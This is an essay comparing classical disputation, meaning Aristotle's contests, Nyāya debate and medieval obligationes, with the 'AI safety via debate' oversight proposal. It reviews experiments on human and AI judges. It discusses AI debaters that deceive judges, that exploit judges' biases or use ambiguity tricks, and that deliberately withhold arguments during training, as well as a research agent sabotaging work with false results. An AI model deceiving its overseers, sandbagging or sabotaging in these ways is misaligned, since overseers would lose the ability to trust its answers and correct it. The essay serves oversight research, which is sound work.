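# Where classical disputation stops being a guide to debate between superhuman AI systems

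## Classical disputation, AI debate and the three conditions

Disputation is oral argument under rules, with a fixed role for each participant. Greek philosophers practised it, medieval universities taught through it, and Indian schools of philosophy wrote manuals on how to do it well. AI debate is a much newer proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge, ideally a person, picks the winner. Designers of AI debates can borrow from some two thousand years of human practice, and the old rules address their problem, which is how to tell a sound argument from one that merely wins. But those rules were developed among people and depend on certain assumptions about them.

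### How a disputation works

A disputation starts from a question with two sides, such as whether the world had a beginning. The respondent defends one side, and the opponent attacks it, usually by putting questions or propositions to the respondent to try to lead him into contradicting himself. Rules limit what each can say. In a common medieval form, the respondent could grant a proposition, deny it, or distinguish two senses of it, and the opponent had to build his case from what the respondent had granted and from written authorities that both accepted. Under the rules, the disputation could end when the respondent contradicted himself, when time ran out, or when a presiding master gave a verdict.

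People who practised disputation noticed early on that the winner is not always right. Greek writers called arguing only to win *eristic* and contrasted it with dialectic, which tests a claim. The *Nyāya-sūtras*, the founding text of an Indian school of logic, distinguish three kinds of debate. In *vāda*, the honest kind, both sides argue from proper evidence and want to establish what is true. In *jalpa*, both sides want to win and may use quibbles and illegitimate rejoinders. In *vitaṇḍā*, the attacker also wants to win, but he defends no thesis of his own and only attacks the other side's.

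By that classification, AI debate is jalpa, because its debaters earn reward only by winning. The proposal depends on whether designers can set up a contest for victory that the true side usually wins.

### The debate game

Developers often train AI systems by having people compare outputs and training the model toward the ones they prefer. This stops working when people can no longer tell a good output from a bad one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving part of the checking to a second AI system. Two models receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge might be instructed, for example, to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. OpenAI's plain-language post of the same title (2018) compares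 the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other side's loss. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) writes this as u₂ = −u₁, where u₁ and u₂ are the two debaters' payoffs. The reward goes to whoever convinces the judge, which can seem perverse. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but thought this would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a training process could apply in advance, so the two models could learn to tell matching lies. When only one can win, each has a reason to expose the other's lies.

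Debate models train by self-play, in which one model argues both sides against copies of itself. Its opponent starts out weak and improves as it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at the board game Go this way, and Irving and colleagues treat Go as a debate that already works. A novice who cannot judge one of AlphaZero's moves can watch two copies of the program play on from it and count the score at the end. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without running a debate, on the theory that the model has learned to open with something it could defend.

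"AI safety via debate" uses the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This goes on until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments, so the judge never sees a full list of considerations for and against each place. If both debaters are strong, the line they choose is evidence of which answer the whole tree would support.

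This makes the format stricter than ordinary discussion, in two ways that would have been familiar to a medieval respondent. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is a good idea. She also loses if a single flaw in her argument is exposed, however many sound points she makes.

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might come to see, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, they hope that at equilibrium (where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone) both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They acknowledge that experiments are needed to determine whether it holds in any particular setting. *Scalable agent alignment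 via reward modeling*, published later in 2018, raised the concern that people might not be able to judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### What the mathematics promises

Irving and colleagues support the bet with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. Roughly, that means it is fast: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI system may hand H a proposed solution to check, H reaches NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify however hard they are to find. Now add an opponent. Alice makes a statement x, Bob answers with y, and Alice can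 force a win on question q exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is some x that makes H accept whatever y Bob picks. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every", and as far as anyone knows they reach harder problems each time. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. So with optimal play on both sides, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

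Counting primes shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a count no judge could check directly. She must also state how many there are below 2⁹⁹, which splits the range in half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and after a hundred splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test whether that number is prime.

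The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge who never errs, and Irving and colleagues warn that their complexity arguments are only analogies. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. They also think an AI system's advantage over people is more likely to come mainly from facts it has learned about the world that people have not than from computation.

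That doubt matters a good deal for any comparison with disputation. Debaters can narrow a dispute about a calculation to a step the judge can check, but if they disagree about a fact the judge cannot access, narrowing the dispute only leads back to that fact. Irving and colleagues concede this with the example of a coin flip. If nobody ever shows the judge the coin, there is no useful debate about whether it landed heads.

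Lechner and colleagues then treat debate as a learning problem, in which the debaters must learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. They prove that in some cases two adversarial debaters cannot learn the right answers, whereas two cooperating debaters, who raise objections in good faith, need to make only a constant number of mistakes. This is an existence proof about constructed cases and does not predict how real training will go, but it lends some mathematical support to the old preference for vāda over jalpa.

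### What debate still needs

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. In the paper's example, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to answer honestly, and then has to defend four claims: that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game means being mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

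The argument needs exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters are not holding back. A model might avoid certain strong counterarguments throughout training so that training never reinforces them, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody currently knows how to rule this out reliably. The argument also needs an answer to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a new protocol for these, but it covers only questions whose answers do not depend on small errors in the parts.

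AI debate also needs good human input, meaning judges who reliably reward correct answers. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training. Systematic errors, which a judge makes predictably on a certain kind of case, do not average out, and people do make them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested 369 human judges and found that verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used rhetoric aimed at known biases, in debates chosen because they were likely to show an effect.

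Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes under a faultless judge, but k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where a learner gets feedback one case at a time, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. Their result assumes worst-case wrong verdicts, so it does not contradict the point about random noise. But a debater that had learned where its judge goes wrong might well produce something close to the worst case.

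Buhl and colleagues call their argument "not strong with current techniques". They limit it to settings where a few errors cannot do serious damage and to systems that are not extremely superhuman.

### Three conditions that people supplied

Human disputation also had to deal with tricks and biased judges, and it did so partly through its rules and partly through the circumstances of the participants. They were often of similar competence, so even if a trick fooled one of them, another had a fair chance of noticing it. They shared background knowledge, which gave them premises and texts from which to start an attack. They also had reputational stakes, because anyone who won by cheating would have to face the same colleagues again.

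Similar competence covers both how the disputants compare with each other and how they compare with whoever judges them. The *Charaka Samhita*, an ancient Indian medical treatise with advice on debating, treats these separately. It classifies opponents as superior, equal or inferior, and separately classifies audiences as learned or ignorant.

Self-play, in which the same model argues both sides, gives the debaters equal ability with almost no extra effort. Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on this parity, since a debater who is much stronger than the other may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. The remaining imbalance comes from who speaks first. Experimenters can measure it and correct for it by having both debaters speak at once or by holding two debates with the order swapped.

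Training tends to erode parity between judge and debaters, because the debaters improve and the judge usually does not. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, the judge is a weaker AI model that stays fixed throughout. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate had the best success rate for a given gap in skill, but success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. The kind of judge seems to matter too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but gave mixed results with weaker AI judges.

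The capability gap is the difference in skill between debaters and judge. It was hard to study directly in 2018, because AI systems were still worse than people at most things worth debating. Irving and colleagues therefore used an information gap, in which the debaters hold evidence that the judge cannot see. Two search programs saw a handwritten digit, committed to different labels for it, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program that saw only those pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six chosen by the debaters. This result is encouraging, but the debaters had no way to lie about a pixel. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also uses an information gap, with a story that only the debaters can read in full. In both experiments the judge is missing evidence, which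 is a different handicap from being unable to follow an argument.

"Superhuman" here means better than the judge at the task, so a system can be superhuman for one judge and task but not for another. Persuasion is a current example. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Much of the advantage seems to have come from volume, since the AI wrote about 294 words per reply and the debaters about 54. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Short turns in an AI debate might therefore remove some of the advantage. But the study measured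 changes of opinion on policy questions, so it doesn't show whether this kind of persuasive skill helps the true side more than the false one.

The classical traditions met the three conditions unevenly, so each practice has to be compared with AI debate separately. Vāda could take place between a proponent and his own teacher, who were hardly equals. The rabbis who answered Christian theologians in public in thirteenth-century France and Aragon shared only some scriptures with their opponents, and they risked more than their reputations. If a practice worked without one of the conditions, that is some evidence that AI debate can work without it too. If the practice depended on the condition, its rule probably needs changing before it will work between machines.

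## Aristotle's question-and-answer contests and the need for shared premises

Greek disputation depended more openly on shared premises than on the other two conditions. In *Topics*, a handbook from the fourth century BC, Aristotle set out to find a method for arguing about any problem from generally accepted opinions, and for defending a position without contradicting oneself. Most of the handbook is a catalogue of argument patterns, but its eighth and last book explains how to conduct a contest.

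### How a contest ran

In a contest, the answerer, whom later writers called the respondent, took up a thesis, and the questioner tried to make him contradict it. The questioner could ask only yes-or-no questions and could use only the answers as premises. He won if the answers implied the contradictory of the thesis, meaning the statement that is true exactly when the thesis is false. Otherwise, the answerer won.

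Here is an invented contest in five lines:

1. The answerer's thesis is that every pleasure is good.
2. The questioner asks whether everything good makes the person who has it better, and the answerer says yes.
3. The questioner asks whether getting drunk is a pleasure, at least for some people, and the answerer says yes.
4. The questioner asks whether getting drunk makes those people better, and the answerer says no.
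5. The questioner concludes that some pleasure is not good, which contradicts the thesis.

The questioner needed no special knowledge of pleasure to do this, and until the last line he asserted nothing.

Both sides had to prepare beforehand. Aristotle tells the questioner to choose his line of attack, then put his questions in order in his head, and only then ask them. A philosopher working alone has to do only the first step, since nobody can refuse him a premise. Aristotle advises the answerer to try attacking the thesis himself before he defends it, and to avoid theses that hardly anyone believes, such as the claim that nothing ever moves.

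Once the questions start, Aristotle wants the questioner to draw the most extreme paradoxes from the thesis. The answerer tries to show, by commenting as he answers, that the thesis, not he, is to blame for them. If a proposed premise is relevant to the thesis and generally accepted, Aristotle says he should admit this but point out that granting it would refute the thesis. If it is relevant but absurd, he should concede that the conclusion would follow from it but refuse to grant it. He can freely grant an irrelevant premise, but if most people don't believe it, he should say so to avoid looking like a simpleton. If he does all this and still loses, he can fairly say that the thesis was bad.

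Aristotle mentions no judge in these chapters, but he probably imagined onlookers, because he cares about how well people will think the answerer has argued. This kind of contest hardly needs a judge, since anyone who remembers the answers can work out whether they contradict the thesis.

### Accepted opinions

The answerer could always avoid defeat by refusing every premise, so the contest needs a standard for what he ought to grant. Aristotle's standard is accepted opinion (*endoxa*), which he defines as what is believed by everyone, by most people, or by the wise, whether all of them, most of them or the most famous. Reasoning from accepted opinions is *dialectical*. A *demonstration*, the kind of proof a science aims at, starts from true and basic premises. *Contentious* reasoning starts from premises that only seem to be accepted opinions, or draws a conclusion that only seems to follow.

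A premise also has to be better accepted than the conclusion it supports, because Aristotle holds that someone who reasons correctly argues from what is more accepted and more familiar. He derives from this what the answerer should grant. If most people reject the thesis, the questioner is arguing toward something most people accept, so the answerer should grant only premises that they accept even more readily. If the thesis is popular, the questioner is arguing toward something unpopular, so the answerer should grant every accepted opinion, and even unpopular ones that are less unpopular than the conclusion.

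By this rule, the answerer in the example conceded too early. Most people think that some pleasures are bad, but far fewer would agree that everything good makes its owner better. Good weather, for example, doesn't. He should therefore have refused the premise on the second line and made the questioner look for a stronger one.

The rule matters because an argument gives people a reason to change their minds only if they are surer of its premises than they were of its conclusion. When every premise was an accepted opinion, everyone present could check each step by asking whether they too would have said yes, and at the end could check whether the conclusion followed. They didn't need to know as much about the subject as the disputants did.

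Accepted opinions can be false. Aristotle admits that people in practice contests sometimes argue for false conclusions, and sometimes from false premises, because a person may believe a falsehood more firmly than a truth. A contest therefore tests whether a thesis fits with what people already believe, and it can't correct a mistake they all share. This seriously limits the method's value for superhuman systems, which would presumably be most useful where accepted opinion is wrong or where nobody has an opinion yet.

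Aristotle was also confident that people would notice a bad premise. He writes that the fallacy in a contentious argument is obvious at once, usually even to people who don't understand much. This assumption seems reasonable when the person who invents the trick is only a little cleverer than the person who hears it, but there is no reason to expect it to hold when the difference is very large. Aristotle also didn't expect disputants to make things easy for each other. He thought it a fault to use more steps than an argument needs, but he told them to practise hiding where their questions were going.

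Aristotle recommends using deduction against trained dialecticians and induction against the crowd. Induction here means getting people to agree to several particular cases and then to the general rule. A skilled disputant can thus choose a form of argument that a weaker one can follow. In an AI debate, a debater has a reason to do the same only if the judge's understanding helps that debater win.

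### Partners who spoil the argument

Aristotle wrote his rules about granting premises for people inquiring together, not for people who only wanted to win. He distinguishes shared inquiry from teaching and competition. In teaching, the learner should say what he thinks, since nobody is trying to teach him anything false. In a competition, the questioner tries by any means to appear to be making progress, and the answerer tries to appear unaffected. Aristotle says nobody had left any rules for shared inquiry, so he would have to supply some himself.

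Those rules only work between two willing people. Aristotle says that neither side can produce a good argument alone, and that whoever hinders the common work is a bad partner, whether a questioner who asks contentious questions or an answerer who won't grant the obvious. He makes an exception for mere contestants, who have no common aim because only one of them can win. AI debaters are mere contestants in this sense, since their payoffs are opposite by design. Calling one of them a bad partner would have no effect unless the judge could spot the bad behaviour and make that debater lose for it.

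Aristotle's own remedy was to choose partners carefully. Aristotle warns against arguing with just anyone, because some people will try anything to avoid seeming beaten, and arguments with them always go bad. It is fair to try anything in return, he adds, but it isn't good form. Developers can't follow this advice with AI debaters. They train the debaters by rewarding victory, which tends to produce the sort of opponent that Aristotle told his readers to avoid. (He also suggests arguing with yourself when nobody else is around, which is as close as he comes to self-play, but that was an exercise and carried no prize.)

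An argument between sincere opponents can also fail if one rejects the premises the other has to start from. A later maxim, not found in Aristotle, expresses this as *contra principia negantem non est disputandum*, or "one cannot dispute with someone who denies the principles". The medieval theologian John Duns Scotus wrote something very close to it, and the English jurist Edward Coke used it in the seventeenth century to explain that a maxim of law is a proposition everyone must grant without proof.

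In *Topics*, Aristotle describes disputants who defended Heraclitus's view that good and evil are the same thing. They refused to admit that contraries cannot belong to the same thing at the same time, because Heraclitus's principles required them to deny it. A questioner wins by producing a contradiction, so he has little hope of embarrassing an answerer who has accepted contradictions from the start.

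The philosopher Karl Popper objected to the maxim because he thought it implied that people cannot rationally discuss anything fundamental. He has a point, and Aristotle would have partly agreed. Aristotle says that one use of dialectic is to discuss the first principles of the sciences through accepted opinions about them. People who disagree about one principle can often fall back on another that they share. So a disputation needs some shared premises, but no particular set of them. It runs into trouble when the participants have no shared premises left, and this could happen to a judge listening to superhuman debaters even if nobody denies anything.

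### When the judge hasn't seen the evidence

A judge may be unable to assess a debater's argument because of an information gap or a capability gap. A juror in a fraud trial who has never seen the accounts has an information gap, and somebody can close it by showing them to her. If she has the accounts in front of her but cannot tell whether they add up to fraud, she has a capability gap, and showing them to her again won't help.

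Most experiments have studied the first problem because it is easy to create. Experimenters need only a text and a judge who hasn't read it. They usually take the text from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories.

In an early experiment, judges could see the story but had only 90 seconds to choose between two answers. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, with up to three quotations in support of each. The judges were 194 crowdworkers. With the story alone, they were right between 62.5% and 70.2% of the time, depending on how the experimenters had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to between 72.3% and 74.0%, but adding the arguments as well brought no further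 improvement (67.7% to 71.7%). About a quarter of the workers later surveyed said they distrusted the arguments.

The writers in that study had not replied to each other, which might explain the result. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments and counterarguments were right 72.2% of the time, not a significant difference.

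Debate did better once experimenters hid the story completely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted real quotations in yellow, so the judge knew that they were word for word. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Judges scored

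log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops at once on 50% scores −1. One who stops at once on 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so bluffing is expensive.

Judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies, where a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. On average, they saw only 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, accuracy did not detectably differ between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), perhaps because GPT-4 quoted too little and was bad at lying.

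Verified quotations partly fill the role that accepted opinions had for Aristotle, because they give the judge and both debaters a starting point that none of them can dispute. The opponent seems to fill part of that role too. Consultants quoted more per round than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone consultant has to fall back on evidence because the judge has no other reason to believe him, whereas in a debate a claim gains credit when an informed opponent fails to refute it. Aristotle's answerer gave a claim similar credit by saying yes. An opponent's failure to refute a claim supports it only if the opponent is good enough to see what is wrong with it and has a reason to say so.

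Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar test with AI debaters and both AI and human judges. Their software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and they told the judges to trust only verified quotations. AI judges were right 48% of the time with no help, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. For human judges, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

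They also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of an argument and having another model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more, whereas more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is consistent with the consultancy result. In its experiments, a single AI model argued with a person, and arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. The gain in accuracy from persuasion therefore seems to depend on having an opponent.

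None of this is much evidence about the capability gap. Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking the text but "otherwise as capable", and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a "limited notion of expertise gap". The judges' errors also suggest that they could follow the arguments well enough but lacked evidence. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present an important piece of evidence, while in only 4% did the right answer require a large inference beyond the text.

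### When the judge can see everything

To study the capability gap separately, experimenters have to show the judge the whole problem. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks than in the experiments with hidden stories. This suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters fetching evidence rather than from better reasoning by the judge. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies also used different judges and rules.

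In the 2026 experiments, a strong model (the proposer) wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. A critic, another instance of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer argued alone. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

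The experimenters scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is how often that verdict is correct when the judge gives it, and R is how often the judge gives it when it is correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves them all is 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

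| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Right verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
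| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped on three pairings and made no difference on the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have approved.

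*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains the split by whether the critic offers a "usable advantage". The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is without seeing any arguments, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The last column of the table shows how sharply checking fell for gpt-oss-20B once a critic was present.

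A large gap in problem-solving ability did not by itself prevent debate from working. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it judged much better with a critic's help. The critic could point to a place where the proposed rule didn't fit the grids or, for code, to an input on which the program would fail. A judge may be able to check such an objection even if it could never have found it. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference.

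Five pairings are still limited evidence, and in the two that failed, both parts of the condition were missing, so we can't tell which mattered more. The critics were also free to agree with a correct solution and had not been trained to win. Where debate helped, the judges' accuracy ended up within three points of their critics'. If training taught a critic to invent convincing objections, the judge's accuracy might well fall along with the critic's honesty.

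### What a verified quotation can replace

In one question from the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, two writers argue for different answers about what the alien ship in a story mainly cares about. Both quote the same passage, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. One concludes that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, while the other concludes that the masters are bounty hunters, since bounty hunters want their captives unharmed. The quotation is genuine, and the writers disagree only about what follows from it.

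An ordinary reader can see that the second writer is guessing. The first writer's best reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove this, because a quotation can show only what a text contains. The judge has to rely on the opponent's failure to produce a counterexample, which is reasonable if the opponent has read the story and wants to win.

Verified quotation is a good replacement for accepted opinions when the missing premise is evidence that somebody can show. In one respect it is better, since the judge can learn something that nobody in the room believed beforehand. But it doesn't help a judge who has all the evidence and cannot follow the step from evidence to conclusion. Aristotle's requirement that premises be more acceptable than the conclusion still applies there, and the judge is the one who must be able to accept them. A theorem that only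 the debaters understand doesn't meet this requirement even if they quote it accurately, but an input that makes a program fail does if the judge can trace the program.

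## The medieval obligatio and consistency as a test

Aristotle's answerer normally chose a thesis that somebody might believe, and he lost if his answers contradicted it. Medieval logicians kept this consistency test in the *obligatio*, a form of disputation common in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, but usually applied it to a statement that everybody present knew to be false. The respondent agreed to treat the statement as true and then had to answer a series of proposals without contradicting himself. The name means "obligation", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, the only duties involved were logical, and undergraduates studied the game as part of logic.

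The respondent defended a falsehood on purpose, so winning couldn't show that he was right. An AI debater may also be defending a falsehood, and the obligatio shows how far a judge can rely on contradictions to expose it.

### The rules of positio

The most common form was *positio*, or positing. The opponent posits a statement, and the game begins only if the respondent admits it. Several authors told the respondent to admit only statements that could be true. The opponent then proposes further statements one at a time, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each one. The game runs until the opponent says *cedat tempus*, which can mean that time is up or that he wants a pause to point out a mistake.

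Walter Burley, an English logician of the early fourteenth century, gave what became more or less the standard rules for answering:

1. If the proposed statement follows from the posited statement and the earlier answers, concede it.
2. If it conflicts with them, deny it.
3. If it neither follows nor conflicts, it is *irrelevant*, and the respondent answers from what he knows. He concedes it if he knows it is true, denies it if he knows it is false, and otherwise doubts it.

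"Earlier answers" here means everything he has conceded, plus the opposite of everything he has denied.

Suppose the opponent posits "every man is running" to a respondent who is sitting. The opponent then proposes "you are running" and "you are a man", in either order.

| Order | Proposed statement | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running first | You are running | Deny | It is irrelevant, and he is sitting down |
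| | You are a man | Deny | If every man is running and he isn't, he is not a man |
| Man first | You are a man | Concede | It is irrelevant, and it is true |
| | You are running | Concede | Every man is running, and he has conceded that he is a man |

"You are running" is irrelevant in the first game because "every man is running" implies it only with the added premise that the respondent is a man. Once he has denied that he is running, he has to deny being a man as well. In the second game he correctly grants both proposals. The posited statement and the facts are the same in both games, and only the order of the proposals differs.

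A respondent may even have to change his answer within a single game. Suppose the opponent posits "it is raining in Paris or you are in Rome" to a respondent in Oxford. When asked whether it is raining in Paris, the respondent doubts it, because he has no news of the weather there. He then denies that he is in Rome. If the opponent asks about Paris again, the respondent must concede that it is raining there, because that follows from the posited statement and his denial.

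The third rule depends on facts outside the game, and it works only if the players share knowledge of those facts. Nobody can tell whether the respondent answered an irrelevant proposal correctly without knowing what he knew. This is easy when the proposal is about whether a man in plain view is sitting down. Popek, in *Medieval Obligationes*, makes the condition explicit by having the two players agree on background knowledge before the game begins. A judge watching a superhuman respondent could apply the third rule only to matters that the judge also knows about. On other matters, the respondent could concede a falsehood as an irrelevant truth, and the judge would have no grounds for objecting.

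### Why a careful respondent never loses

If the posited statement could be true, the respondent can always avoid contradiction. To prove this, let S be everything he has committed himself to so far. Suppose that S is consistent and the opponent proposes p.

- If S together with p is contradictory, then S implies not-p.
- If S together with not-p is contradictory, then S implies p.
- If both were contradictory, S would imply both p and not-p, so S would already be inconsistent, which it isn't.

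So he can safely add at least one of p and not-p. S starts with a single statement that could be true, so it is consistent at the start, and it stays consistent throughout the game. Burley's rules always pick a safe answer. The first two rules apply when only one answer is safe. The third applies when both are, and answering "I doubt it" adds nothing to S.

A respondent who contradicts himself has therefore made a mistake in logic or forgotten something. Neither his failure nor his success is evidence of whether the posited statement is true. Historians still disagree about what the game was for. They have suggested that it was an exercise, an examination, a theory of counterfactual reasoning, or an ancestor of the modern thesis defence, but none of these accounts describes it as a way to find out whether the statement is true.

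Even with this proof, the game is hard to play. To check whether a statement follows from a set of others, the respondent may have to consider every combination of facts that the set leaves open. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, so people rely on insight and memory, and they make mistakes. A liar doesn't need to obey the third rule, so he can stay consistent more easily by choosing one imaginary situation in which his claim is true and describing it in every answer. A situation that could exist contains no contradictions, so his answers won't contain any either. He still has to imagine it in enough detail and remember the details.

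Contradiction exposes human liars because they find it hard to keep their answers consistent. A model that can reread the entire transcript before each answer has a considerable advantage, and no rule of logic prevents it from staying perfectly consistent. Very capable systems would still have limits, since checking consistency can take a lot of computation, but the judge would have to hope that those limits are low enough for a lying system to contradict itself.

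Irving and colleagues bet that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their bet relies on more than internal consistency, because the liar's story also has to fit whatever the judge can check. In the prime-counting debate, Alice's false counts can add up in every round, and she loses only because the judge can test the last number.

Under Burley's rules, the opponent can start from any possible statement that the respondent knows is false and make him concede anything compatible with it. Suppose the opponent posits "you are in Rome" to a layman in Oxford. The opponent then proposes "either you are not in Rome or you are a bishop". This is irrelevant, and it is true because the respondent is not in Rome, so he concedes it. When the opponent next proposes "you are a bishop", it follows from what has been granted, and the respondent has to concede that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy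 gives this argument as an objection to reading positio as counterfactual reasoning, since being in Rome wouldn't make anybody a bishop. This result should also worry anyone who plans to check an argument one inference at a time, because a judge who has accepted a single false premise can follow valid steps to many false conclusions.

### Questioning a copy

In positio the correct answer depends on what came before, and a debater can abuse this by waiting for an objection before deciding what its words mean. Suppose Alice claims that the First World War spanned six calendar years, three from 1914 to 1916 and three from 1916 to 1918. She lists 1914, 1915 and 1916 if Bob attacks the first half, and 1916, 1917 and 1918 if he attacks the second. Each half holds up on its own, but the total is wrong because she has counted 1916 twice. The trick is easy to spot here but much harder to spot in an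 argument that depends on hundreds of definitions.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people that they had run at OpenAI, and how they had changed the rules in response to what went wrong. One of their remedies for ambiguity was cross-examination, in which a debater may question an earlier version of its opponent that has not seen the later part of the exchange, and quote the answer to the judge. Bob asks the earlier Alice which half 1916 belongs to. Whichever half she names, he attacks the other one, and she can no longer put 1916 there.

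This is hard to arrange with people, because they can't choose to forget what was just said. With a language model, experimenters can simply run the same model again and leave the later messages out of its input.

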